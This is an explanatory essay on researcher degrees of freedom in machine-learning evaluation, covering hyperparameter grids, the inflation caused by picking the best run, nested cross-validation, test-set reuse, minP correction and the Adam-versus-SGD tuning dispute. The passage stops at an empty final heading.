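# Researcher degrees of freedom in machine-learning evaluation: hyperparameter grids, chosen configurations, seeds and multiverse analysis

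## Analytic choices, hyperparameters and the question a comparison asks

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices open to whoever designs, runs and analyses a study. Psychologists, for example, decide when to stop recruiting volunteers and which answers to discard as careless, while machine-learning researchers decide how long to train a model, which existing method it has to beat and which examples count towards the score. Most published results come from one combination of such choices, and another that is just as defensible may give a different number or even change which method comes out best. Psychologists named the problem in 2011, and machine-learning researchers have since borrowed much of their vocabulary.

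### Origins in psychology

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011), which set out to demonstrate the false claim that a song can change a listener's age. The researchers asked 20 undergraduates to listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and then to give their date of birth. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they found that the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others. The p-value was 0.040, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4 times in 100 if the song had no effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

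That account is accurate but incomplete. The experimenters tested 34 students and played some of them a third song, which they dropped from the analysis. They also asked roughly ten other questions, including one about Canadian quarterbacks. They looked at the results after about every ten participants and had no rule for when to stop. Without the father's age in the analysis, the gap shrank and the p-value rose to 0.33.

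Simmons and colleagues measured the damage such freedom does by simulating experiments on pure noise, 15,000 for each scenario, so that every significant result was a false positive (a finding of an effect where none exists). With no freedom, the false-positive rate is 5%. Choosing among two outcome measures and their average raised it to 9.5%, and adding ten observations per group whenever the first test was not significant raised it to 7.7%. Choosing whether to include participants' gender in the analysis gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four raised the rate to 61%. In 2011 they recommended that researchers disclose every measure and condition and decide in advance when to stop collecting data. Looking back in *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) put the most weight on preregistration, which means registering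 the analysis plan before seeing the data.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that analytic choices can make a p-value misleading even when a researcher doesn't cheat and runs only one analysis. Let *y* be the data, *φ* all the choices that go into a test, and *T* the result. A researcher who fixes the choices beforehand computes *T(y; φ)*, and her p-value has its usual meaning. A researcher who runs many tests and reports the best one is fishing. Gelman and Loken think it is common for a researcher to do something in between, running a single test but settling its details after looking at the data, so that she computes *T(y; φ(y))*. If the data had been different, she would have run a different, equally sensible test. A p-value describes what would happen over repeated samples, so it loses its usual meaning when the test would change from sample to sample.

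In their invented example, Democrats and Republicans take a short mathematics test worded around either health care or the military. The theory predicts only that the wording matters. An effect found only among men would fit the theory, since men may be more ideological, and so would an effect found only among women, who may be more sensitive to context. One scientific hypothesis thus corresponds to many statistical ones, and a researcher can choose among them in good faith.

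One of their real cases was a 2013 study by Kristina Durante and two colleagues, which reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and women in relationships more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. Gelman and Loken pointed out that the reverse pattern would have suited an evolutionary story equally well. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the raw answers in every way they considered reasonable, and called the whole collection of analyses a multiverse. They had five ways of dividing the menstrual cycle into days of high and low fertility, two ways of dating the next period, three ways of sorting women into single and attached, three rules for excluding irregular cycles, and two for excluding uncertain answers. This gave 180 combinations for the first of the two surveys, or 120 after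 they removed those that contradicted themselves.

In the first survey, Durante's team had found an interaction between fertility and relationship status in how religious the women were (p = 0.012). Only 7 of the 120 analyses gave a significant result. For voting preference, which only the second survey covered, 46% of 210 analyses gave one. Some of the instability came from one badly worded answer option, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe either a single woman or one in a relationship.

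Steegen and colleagues drew their options, where they could, from earlier papers by Durante and her collaborators. Their analysis therefore shows what Durante's team might plausibly have reported, which is narrower than the best estimate of the effect. Gelman, one of the originators, still sees it that way. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, 2026) describes the original multiverse as mostly a tool for reflection and critique, and warns against taking the method too seriously as a way to settle questions.

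The fertility study also involved unusually many analytic choices, as Steegen and colleagues acknowledged, so it is a poor guide to how much analysts differ in general. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland et al., 2026) is a better one. It took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim. It measured effects in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20.

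Conclusions held up better than numerical results. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Every reanalyst upheld the original conclusion for 34% of the 100 claims, which is a separate count from the earlier 34%. Analysts who considered themselves highly expert in statistics were no more likely than the rest to agree with the original paper. The organisers left out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose published result they could not reproduce, which probably makes the literature look more reliable than it is. On the other hand, some reanalysts may have looked for a different answer.

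Such figures also need care because analysts who differ may disagree about method, or may be answering different questions without noticing. Rohrer and colleagues cite a critique of an earlier project of the same kind, in which the spread of results fell greatly once the critics kept only the analyses that plausibly aimed at the same quantity. Machine-learning researchers often mix up these two kinds of difference too.

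### The parts of a machine-learning experiment

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit a set of examples. The computer finds the weights, but somebody has to choose the settings for that process beforehand. These settings are called hyperparameters. One is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Training never settles if the learning rate is too high and takes too long if it is too low. Other hyperparameters include the number of training steps, the batch size (how many examples are used for each adjustment) and the weight decay (a steady pull on the weights towards zero).

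A configuration is one complete assignment of values to all the settings of a run, apart from the seed. A search space is the set of configurations from which a search may choose. The simplest kind is a grid, which contains every combination of a few listed values for each hyperparameter. Three learning rates, two batch sizes and two values of weight decay make a grid of 12 configurations. Steegen and colleagues multiplied options in the same way to get their 180 combinations. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a universe as a sequence of choices, one for each decision, and the full multiverse as the set of all such sequences. The tuning budget is the number of configurations a researcher tries for one method, or the computing used to try them.

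Training uses random numbers, typically to set the starting weights and shuffle the examples. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. Changing it usually changes the score slightly, even when the complete configuration stays the same.

Researchers also divide their data. They fit the weights on the training set, compare configurations on the validation set, and score the chosen configuration on the test set. They need separate data for the last step because the best of many configurations usually owes part of its lead to luck on the validation examples. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), which examines AI systems that carry out research on their own, states the usual rule that researchers should keep the test set apart and use it once, at the end.

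In practice, some well-known image and language projects have chosen settings on the same data they used to report results, as Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) document in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. The reason is often practical. For example, the organisers of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, withhold the labels of the official test sets, so researchers use the development set for both purposes.

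### Where the fault lies

In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) apply the psychologists' argument to machine learning, comparing a researcher who searches over hyperparameters until the desired result appears to one who tries analyses until a p-value drops below 0.05. The comparison is useful but limited. A psychologist who tries twenty analyses and reports one misleads her readers, but an engineer can legitimately try twenty learning rates and report the best, provided that she discloses the search and scores the winner on fresh data.

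The difference is partly one of aims. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, contrast the psychologist, who wants to know what causes a behaviour, with the machine-learning researcher, who wants a model that predicts well on new data. Good settings are part of such a model, and a procedure for finding them is often part of the proposed method. Bell and Kampman concede that it is hard to preregister the outcome of what is really exploration, and suggest that researchers could instead declare the search space or the tuning algorithm in advance.

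In Gelman and Loken's terms, the search on the validation set is open fishing, but the researcher fixes *φ* before she turns to the held-out test set, without using any test data. Her final score is therefore an unbiased estimate for the configuration she chose. The score may not hold for other configurations, and it does not make a comparison fair if nobody tuned the rival method.

Selective reporting is one real fault, while the search itself is seldom the problem. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* gives a simple example of selective reporting, in which researchers run many methods on the test set and then publish the one that did well.

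Unequal search distorts comparisons between methods. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers can use their freedom in designing a comparison to put their own method ahead of the baseline, the existing method they compare it with. Fregonara and colleagues tested one form of unequal search with eight models on each of five benchmarks, running 30 searches of 30 configurations per model, or 36,000 trained models in all. When they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor. When they tuned every model on the test set, only 2 of the 40 did, and each overtook a model whose score differed from its own by less than ordinary run-to-run variation.

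Every score was still too high on average, and the three do not recommend the practice. They used simple random searches and gave each model the same tuning budget, so the inequality was in the data used for selection. Within those limits, breaking a textbook rule equally for all models did far less harm to the rankings than breaking it for only one side of the comparison.

A researcher can search hyperparameters fairly, report everything and still claim too much. Bell and Kampman ask whether a conclusion holds in general or only in specific instances, and a single tuned comparison is evidence only about one instance. The same problem arises when researchers compare data instead of methods. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) examines studies that compare sets of example instructions by training a language model on each and seeing which model does better.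 Its experiments found that arbitrary hyperparameters could lead to arbitrary conclusions about which data were better, so a result obtained at one learning rate may not hold at another.

### Three questions and six numbers

Suppose a researcher trains two methods, A and B, at three learning rates, and each score below is averaged over enough seeds to make chance negligible.

| | Low rate | Middle rate | High rate |
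|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70 | 80 | 74 |
| Method B | 74 | 79 | 80 |

At the middle rate, A wins by 1 point. This is a comparison at a fixed configuration, and it shows which method does better under exactly these settings. An engineer whose system has to run at the middle rate needs nothing more. But identical settings can still favor one method, and here the middle rate is the best one for A and not for B. B leads by 4 points at the low rate and by 6 at the high rate. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another.

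When each method uses its best rate, they tie at 80. This comparison suits someone who intends to tune whichever method she adopts and can try three rates. In a real study, she would pick each method's rate on validation data, then compare the methods at those rates on test data. The tie is also specific to these three rates, and a finer grid might break it.

On average, B wins by 3 points, 77.7 to 74.7. The average matters to a user who cannot tune and may end up at any of the three rates. Weighting the rates equally is also a choice. If nine in ten users settle on the middle rate and the rest split evenly between the other two, the averages become 79.2 for A and 78.8 for B, which puts A ahead again.

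Each of these answers is correct for its own question. Three researchers who reported "A by 1", "a tie" and "B by 3" would not disagree about any facts, so they would need to state their questions rather than run more experiments. Rohrer and colleagues likewise argue that, in social science multiverses, there is no reason to expect different research questions to have the same answer.

An unequal search can put either method ahead. Suppose B's inventor tries all three rates for B, runs A once at the low rate, and reports 80 for B against 70 for A. A's inventor does the reverse and reports 80 for A against 74 for B. Every score is genuine, yet the two papers disagree by 16 points about the gap between the methods, and neither gap answers any of the three questions. Readers can't detect the problem from the headline numbers, because a baseline run once looks the same as one tuned with care,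 so they need to know which settings each method was allowed to try.

The middle column is still a valid result for one configuration among many, and "A beats B by 1 point at the middle rate" is true. The claim becomes doubtful when it omits the rate and says only that A is "better". Bell and Kampman recommend reporting results for all reasonable hyperparameter choices, which guards against that mistake. But the average over a grid isn't automatically the right answer either. Including the low rate unfairly penalises A if no competent user would ever pick it.

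Sometimes a single configuration is the right thing to report. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans gets one set of weights, trained once with one configuration and one seed. It needs to know how often that system is wrong on the hospital's own patients, not the average over learning rates that the vendor tried and rejected. Similarly, one properly tested model that reaches 80 is enough to show that some model of that size can reach 80. In both cases the claim is about a particular model, and the evidence comes from that model. If the vendor retrains the system next year on new scans, the old score no longer establishes how often it is wrong. The hospital then depends on how the training method behaves across seeds and data, and perhaps across learning rates.

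## How picking the best of many runs changes a score

The best of many configurations is usually ahead partly because of luck, so its score tends to be too high even if the researcher ran every experiment correctly. A short calculation gives the size of the error.

### The expected maximum

Suppose that *K* configurations all have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would answer 80% of an endless supply of new examples correctly. The researcher scores each one on its own sample of 1,000 test items. Some samples are easier than others by chance, so the scores scatter around 80%. Their standard error, or typical distance from 80%, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), which is about 1.26 percentage points.

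Each score is then roughly 80 + 1.26*Z*, where *Z* is a random draw from the standard bell curve. The highest score is 80 plus 1.26 times the largest of *K* such draws. Let *F(z)* be the chance that one draw falls below *z*. The largest draw falls below *z* only if all *K* of them do, and for independent draws the chance of that is *F(z)* multiplied by itself *K* times, or *F(z)^K*. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest draw, and averaging *z* over that density gives its expected value:

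*m(K) = ∫ z · K · f(z) · F(z)^(K−1) dz*

*f* is the height of the bell curve. *m* is 0 for one configuration, because nothing was selected, and 1.867 for 20. Since 1.867 × 1.26 is about 2.4, the best of 20 equally good configurations scores 82.4% on average, even though the search has improved nothing.

The calculation so far assumes independent scores, but researchers normally score all their configurations on the same test items. If the items happen to be easy, every score goes up. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two scores. The random error in each score then has a part shared by all configurations, which accounts for a fraction *ρ* of the variance, and a part specific to that configuration, which accounts for the remaining 1 − *ρ*. The shared part does not affect which configuration scores highest, so picking the maximum inflates the score only through the specific part, whose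 standard deviation is √(1 − *ρ*) times the original standard error. With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is √0.2, or 0.447, and the expected inflation falls from 2.4 points to 1.1.

| Configurations tried | *m(K)* | Inflation, independent scores | Inflation, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.539 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
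| 20 | 1.867 | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 2.508 | 3.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations. Going from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles it. It shrinks as the test set grows, since four times as many items halve the standard error.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the same quantity in their searches of 30 configurations. In each search, they chose one configuration by test score and one by validation score, then compared the two on the test set. The average gain from choosing on the test set was between 0.08 and 0.18 points for eight networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It was 0.7 to 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a much smaller set of artificial signals, and 0.2 to 2.8 points on three language tasks. Both rules picked the same configuration in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches,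 so the gain in those searches was zero. When they rescored the CIFAR-10 choices on 2,000 independently collected images, the difference was indistinguishable from ordinary run-to-run variation, as expected if the gain came from luck.

### Unequal search

If one method gets 20 trials and an identical method gets 3, their best scores average 82.4% and 81.1% when the scores are independent, a gap of about 1.3 points. With a correlation of 0.8 between scores, the gap is 0.6 points. The method with 20 trials also wins in 20 cases out of 23, or 87%, because the 23 scores are interchangeable and each is equally likely to be the highest.

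A separate test set removes this gap. If the researcher scores each method's winner once on 1,000 new items, both average 80%, because the luck that made them winners doesn't carry over to the new items.

But configurations are rarely all equally good. Suppose instead that their true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.26 points, the same as the noise, and that both methods draw their configurations from this distribution. True accuracy and noise then contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of a winner's lead over 80% is real and half is luck. On average, the best of 20 configurations scores 83.3% on the validation data and has a true accuracy of 81.7%, while the best of 3 scores 81.5% and has a true accuracy of 80.8%. The first method therefore still leads by 0.9 points on fresh test data, and more testing would not remove that lead.

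The lead comes entirely from the difference in tuning effort, so it holds for the two configurations but is false if reported as a difference between the two methods. A held-out test set therefore corrects the inflated score but doesn't fix the comparison with a poorly tuned baseline. Only experiments that retune every method can measure how much weak baselines matter in practice.

In the same example, noise in the validation scores led the researcher to pick a worse configuration than the best of the 20. The one she picked averages 81.7% accuracy, while the truly best one has an expected accuracy of 82.4%. Scoring her pick on the test set can help reveal this 0.7-point loss, but it doesn't make the configuration any more accurate.

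### Overfitting the selection criterion

Such losses can be much larger when data are scarce. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) studied the model selection criterion, which is the score that a search tries to improve. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one by cross-validation. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, or folds, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the remaining fold, repeats this for each fold and averages the scores. Because they had written the process that produced the data, they could also compute the true error at each step of the search. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error began to rise after the first 30 to 40 steps, as the search fitted the hyperparameters to accidents of the sample.

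They found the same thing in 13 standard benchmarks, most of them small, using two versions of one classifier. The simple version has a single hyperparameter that controls how quickly the similarity between two examples falls with distance. The flexible version has a separate one for each input feature. Setting these all equal gives the simple version, so the flexible version's best configuration can't be worse. Yet the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On a heart disease data set with 170 training examples and 13 features, the simple version got 16.7% of test cases wrong and the flexible one 22.8%, although the flexible one scored better on the tuning criterion.

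Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance in a selection criterion is at least as important as being right on average. A criterion that varies widely from sample to sample will often rank the wrong configuration first, even if it is correct on average, whereas one that overrates every configuration by five points still ranks them correctly. Enlarging the validation set from 64 to 256 examples brought the chosen hyperparameters much closer to the best ones. They also suggest stopping the search early, tuning fewer hyperparameters, or averaging over several good settings instead of picking one.

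*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies to see how often this happens outside constructed examples. At each point in a search, the current winner is the configuration with the best validation score so far. The paper defines overtuning as the amount by which the final winner's test error exceeds the lowest test error of any winner during the search. Overtuning differs from an inflated score, because validation scores can be far too good without any overtuning if the final winner has the lowest test error of all the winners.

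About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning that the final choice did worse on test data than the default or the first configuration tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning barely improved test performance, because the relative measure is unreliable there. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% had severe overtuning. Most of the records came from random search or fixed grids, so they are weaker evidence about methods that use earlier results to choose each new trial. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes overtuning as an open problem, though one proposal is to draw a new split of the data for every evaluation.

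### Nested cross-validation

Cawley and Talbot's second concern was the score that researchers report after tuning. Researchers commonly took the shortcut of tuning the hyperparameters once on all the data, often during a "preliminary study", and then running cross-validation with those settings fixed. The settings therefore already depend on the data used for testing in each fold, even though the fold trains the model on a separate part.

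The remedy is nested cross-validation. With ten outer folds, the researcher sets aside one tenth of the data and runs the whole search on the other nine tenths, using an inner round of cross-validation to compare configurations. She trains the winner on those nine tenths and scores it on the held-out tenth, which had no influence on the choice. She repeats the whole procedure, including the search, for each remaining tenth and averages the ten scores to get her estimate.

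Cawley and Talbot ran both procedures on the 13 benchmarks, and the shortcut gave the lower error on every one. The difference was often small, such as 0.14 percentage points on the banana data set, but it was 0.5 points on a thyroid data set (3.7% against 4.3%) and 1.2 points on a breast cancer data set (26.3% against 27.5%). They tuned only two hyperparameters. The three classifiers they compared elsewhere in the paper often differed by less than the two procedures did.

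They also showed that a shortcut in tuning can make one classifier appear better than the others. Under a proper protocol, those three classifiers were statistically indistinguishable, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08 across the benchmarks. Cawley and Talbot then re-evaluated only one of them, unchanged, with a popular protocol that needs less computation. This protocol tunes separately on each of the first five splits of the data, then uses the median settings on every split, including those five. The classifier's average rank improved to 1.23, the other two worsened to 2.38 each, and its lead was statistically significant on a standard test.

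Applying the low-compute protocol to every classifier did not fully solve the problem, because it helped some more than others. On five of the 13 benchmarks, it favoured one classifier over another by a statistically significant amount. It helped the least reliable tuning procedures most, because taking the median of five searches hides how much the results of single searches vary.

This seems to conflict with Fregonara and colleagues, who found that rankings hardly changed when every model got the same improper treatment. Differences between the two studies probably explain the conflict. Cawley and Talbot used training sets of 140 to 1,300 examples and compared classifiers of nearly equal accuracy, each with its own tuning procedure. Fregonara and colleagues gave all their models the same random search, and most of the models were further apart. The only two reversals they found were between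 models 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. An equal bias is therefore unlikely to change the order of models that are far apart, but it can when the differences are as small as those many papers report.

Nested cross-validation with ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 configurations requires 1,000 training runs, plus ten more for the winning configurations. This is easy for a small classifier but infeasible for a large language model, so researchers usually split the data once into training, validation and test sets instead. Because the chosen configuration may differ between outer folds, nested cross-validation estimates the performance of the whole training procedure, including the search, rather than that of any one configuration. Cawley and Talbot argue that researchers should be comparing whole procedures anyway. Nested cross-validation also corrects only for the search that takes place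 inside it. If a researcher runs it on 20 new methods and reports only the best score, that score tends to be too high because it is the maximum of 20 noisy estimates.

### Repeated use of one test set

Even a researcher who uses the test set only once shares it with everyone else working on the benchmark. Researchers may score thousands of models on the same items over a decade, and each new paper builds on methods that scored well earlier.

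Picking the best score does limited damage if researchers fix all their models before seeing any scores. As *m(K)* shows, even the luckiest of a thousand models scores only about 3.2 standard errors too high. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) states the general result that the error bound grows with the logarithm of the number of models. The guarantees are far weaker if researchers design each model after seeing earlier scores. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient procedure with *n* examples can reliably answer more than about *n*² questions when each question can depend on earlier answers.

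Adaptive use of a test, in which earlier scores shape later submissions, can inflate a score more than picking the best run does. If someone submits 400 sets of random guesses on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items, the best set will score about 55%. If they then reverse all the answers in each set that scored below 50% and combine the 400 sets by majority vote, the combined answers will score about 69%. This happens because each set is now right slightly more often than wrong on these particular items, and the votes add up. On new items, the combined answers would still be right only half the time. Nobody builds models this way on purpose, but the example shows how much scores alone can reveal about the test items.

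The evidence so far on whether it happens in practice has been reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the photograph collection on which researchers had competed for most of a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and rescored existing models. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

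Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than overfitting. The order of the models stayed almost exactly the same, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The later models' lead therefore grew on the new items, when it should have shrunk if it had come from quirks of the old ones.

Competitions allow a cleaner comparison because the old and new items come from the same source. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions to a public leaderboard and a separate test set decides the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

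Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the Kaggle study, builds such findings into a general account in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He argues that benchmarks succeeded without a theory to justify them. Statisticians told researchers to lock the test set in a vault, and practitioners, he writes, "did the opposite". In his account, model rankings carry over from a benchmark to other data sets, but accuracy figures don't, even when the data sets are similar. As evidence he cites ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images that its creators made the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could. Hardt reports that when they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

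The correlation formula provides part of the explanation. Models scored on the same items share most of their luck, and models that make similar mistakes share even more, so picking the best score benefits little from luck. According to Fregonara and colleagues, a ranking survives if the true difference between two models is larger than the difference in how much each benefits from accidents of the data. On a test set of 50,000 images, a model with 75% accuracy has a standard error of only 0.19 percentage points, so models several points apart easily meet this condition.

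That condition is much harder to meet when two models are half a point apart on 1,000 items. The reassuring studies mostly concern large, popular benchmarks and models that span a wide range of accuracy. They show that the community's repeated use of ImageNet did little harm to the overall ranking of models, but not that a researcher can safely pick the best of 20 runs on a small test set and claim a one-point gain. Hardt's book also lists ways that competition leads researchers to exploit flaws in a benchmark, and in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

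### Correcting for the search with minP

Without fresh data, a researcher can instead calculate how strong the best result would look if there were no real effect. Statisticians have long done this for studies that test many hypotheses. Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) apply it to studies that analyse one hypothesis in many ways, in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*.

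The oldest correction, named after Bonferroni, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This is too strict when the tests largely repeat one another, as different analyses of the same data do. The minP method takes the overlap into account by simulation:

1. Run every analysis on the real data and note the smallest p-value.
2. Shuffle one variable at random, which destroys any real association, then run every analysis again and note the smallest p-value.
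3. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 1,000.
4. Report the share of shuffled data sets whose smallest p-value was at least as small as the real one. This share is the adjusted p-value.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a paper claiming that women who ate breakfast cereal before pregnancy were more likely to have sons (p = 0.0034). The researchers had also tested many other foods. When critics shuffled the babies' sexes, at least one food had a p-value this small about 28% of the time, so the adjusted p-value was 0.28.

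In their own example, they used data from 3,163 brain operations to test whether a patient's blood oxygen level affected later complications. They combined two ways of handling missing values, two models for estimating oxygen between measurements, two ways of setting those models' hyperparameters, two ways of averaging and three statistical tests, which made 48 analyses. They then replaced the real outcomes with coin flips, so that any significant result was a false positive. At least one of the 48 analyses was significant in about 70% of samples of 100 patients and 76% of samples of 3,000. With 48 independent tests the rate would have been 91%, so the overlap between the analyses lowered it, but not by much. With minP the rate stayed at the intended 5%. Bonferroni's correction also kept false positives down but gave fewer significant results in the real data.

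The guarantee applies when there is no effect under any of the analyses. If there is a real effect under some of them, minP may still give a false positive in another. Mandl and colleagues accept this because all 48 analyses address one loosely worded question, and a positive result from any of them would have the same practical consequences.

In machine learning, minP fits best when the models already exist and the open choices concern scoring. Suppose a researcher compares models A and B under 48 combinations of metric, answer-matching rule and exclusion of faulty items, and wants to report the combination that most favours A. If the two models were equally good, it would not matter which answers were labelled A and which B, so she can toss a coin for each test item, swap the two models' answers on heads, rescore all 48 combinations and record the smallest p-value. She must use the same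 swaps for all 48 to preserve the overlap between them. A thousand repetitions take little time because nothing needs retraining. Her conclusion will apply only to these two trained models, not to models trained with new seeds.

Hyperparameters are harder to handle because the researcher must retrain every configuration each time she shuffles the training labels. With 48 configurations and 1,000 shuffles, that makes 48,000 runs, which may be feasible for small models on tables of patient data. Mandl and colleagues suggest that the method could in principle handle a cross-validated error chosen from many variants, if someone can define a sensible way of shuffling. But beating shuffled labels shows only that a model has learned something, which is rarely in doubt. Researchers usually want to know whether it beats a well-tuned rival, and minP can't test that if they never tuned the rival.

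The method also depends on a complete list of the analyses tried. Mandl and colleagues worry about researchers who "forget" some of them, and recommend registering the list before seeing any results. A hold-out set doesn't need this list, because it gives an unbiased score for the final choice however the researcher arrived at it. It is the simpler safeguard when data are plentiful, as they often are in machine learning. The case for minP is strongest in small studies, where setting aside a third of the patients could leave too few to detect an effect.

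## How two reasonable search spaces can give opposite conclusions

Two teams can tune the same methods with equal care, score them on fresh data and still disagree, because they searched different settings. The best-known example is a dispute over optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's weights during training. Whether the popular optimizer Adam loses to older, simpler ones turned out to depend on settings that researchers often don't tune.

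### The dispute over Adam

At each training step, the computer calculates the gradient, which shows how fast the error changes as each weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by its gradient times the learning rate. The heavy-ball method, also called momentum, adds a fraction of the previous step, so that steps in the same direction build up. Adam is an adaptive optimizer, meaning that it scales the step separately for each weight. In simplified form, each weight moves by

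*α · m / (√v + ε)*

where *α* is the learning rate, *m* is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. Dividing by √*v* evens out the steps between weights with large and small gradients. Adam's inventors added *ε* only to avoid dividing by zero, and most researchers leave it at 10⁻⁸.

In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) compared SGD and heavy ball with three adaptive optimizers on four image and language tasks, training each model five times. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, SGD misclassified 7.65% of test images on average, while RMSProp, a relative of Adam and the best of the adaptive optimizers, misclassified 9.60%. Scores varied between runs by only about 0.2 points, too little to explain the gap.

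The tuning looked fair. The researchers tried at least five learning rates for each optimizer and extended the range whenever the best value was at either end. They also tuned the learning-rate decay schedule. They left the other settings at their defaults because searching over everything was infeasible, and the learning rate and its schedule had affected performance most. They concluded that practitioners should reconsider using adaptive methods.

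Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, objected that this search had left out Adam's most useful settings. If *ε* is much larger than √*v*, the denominator is roughly *ε* for every weight, so Adam scales all the updates by about the same amount. Raising *α* in proportion to *ε* then brings Adam's step as close to the heavy-ball step as one likes, so a perfectly tuned Adam can't do worse than heavy ball. The practical question was whether a search of ordinary size could find such settings.

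Choi and colleagues first used the 2017 study's code to tune only the learning rate, and got the same gap. They then tuned *ε* as well, starting from a range of 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ and narrowing it to 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ for Adam. They used 24 trials per optimizer to choose the range and 16 more within it, and all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error.

Adam's scaling does almost nothing when *ε* is a million, so the tie is no evidence that scaling helps on CIFAR-10. But Choi and colleagues also removed the gap with *ε* at its default, by searching the learning-rate schedule more thoroughly. On a larger language task, where they searched *ε* only between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, Adam reached the target error in 60% as many steps as momentum. Across four tasks, the best values of *ε* for the adaptive optimizers spanned ten orders of magnitude, so no single default would have suited them all.

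Choi and colleagues reconciled the two sets of results by defining an optimizer as an update rule together with the list of hyperparameters the user can tune. Adam with a fixed *ε* and Adam with a tunable *ε* are then different optimizers, and one can lose to SGD while the other doesn't. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) later ran a multiverse analysis of the same dispute in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*.

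### Two grids, two conclusions

Cooper, Lu and colleagues reproduced both sides of the dispute in a single study, *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (2021). They trained VGG16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with SGD, heavy ball and Adam. When they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, SGD and heavy ball were clearly more accurate than Adam. When they also searched over Adam's *ε*, all three had essentially the same accuracy.

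They trained every configuration five times, and the spread between runs was small in both experiments. More seeds would only have narrowed the intervals around two incompatible conclusions. Statistically significant results could still conflict, because significance tests account for chance variation within a search, and the disagreement came from the choice of search.

Cooper and colleagues admit they were sure of the outcome beforehand because they knew that Adam could simulate heavy ball. They suggest that a claim limited to small values of *ε* might have held up.

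Their appendix has a less predictable case, in which the ranking reverses. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text with heavy ball and with Nesterov's method, a variant of momentum, and tried both optimizers on each of two reasonable-looking grids of learning rates. Nesterov's method did better on the grid of 1, 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40, while heavy ball did better on the grid of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The longer grid includes every rate in the shorter one, so, chance aside, Nesterov's best rate must have been one that the shorter grid skipped.

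### A demon with a budget

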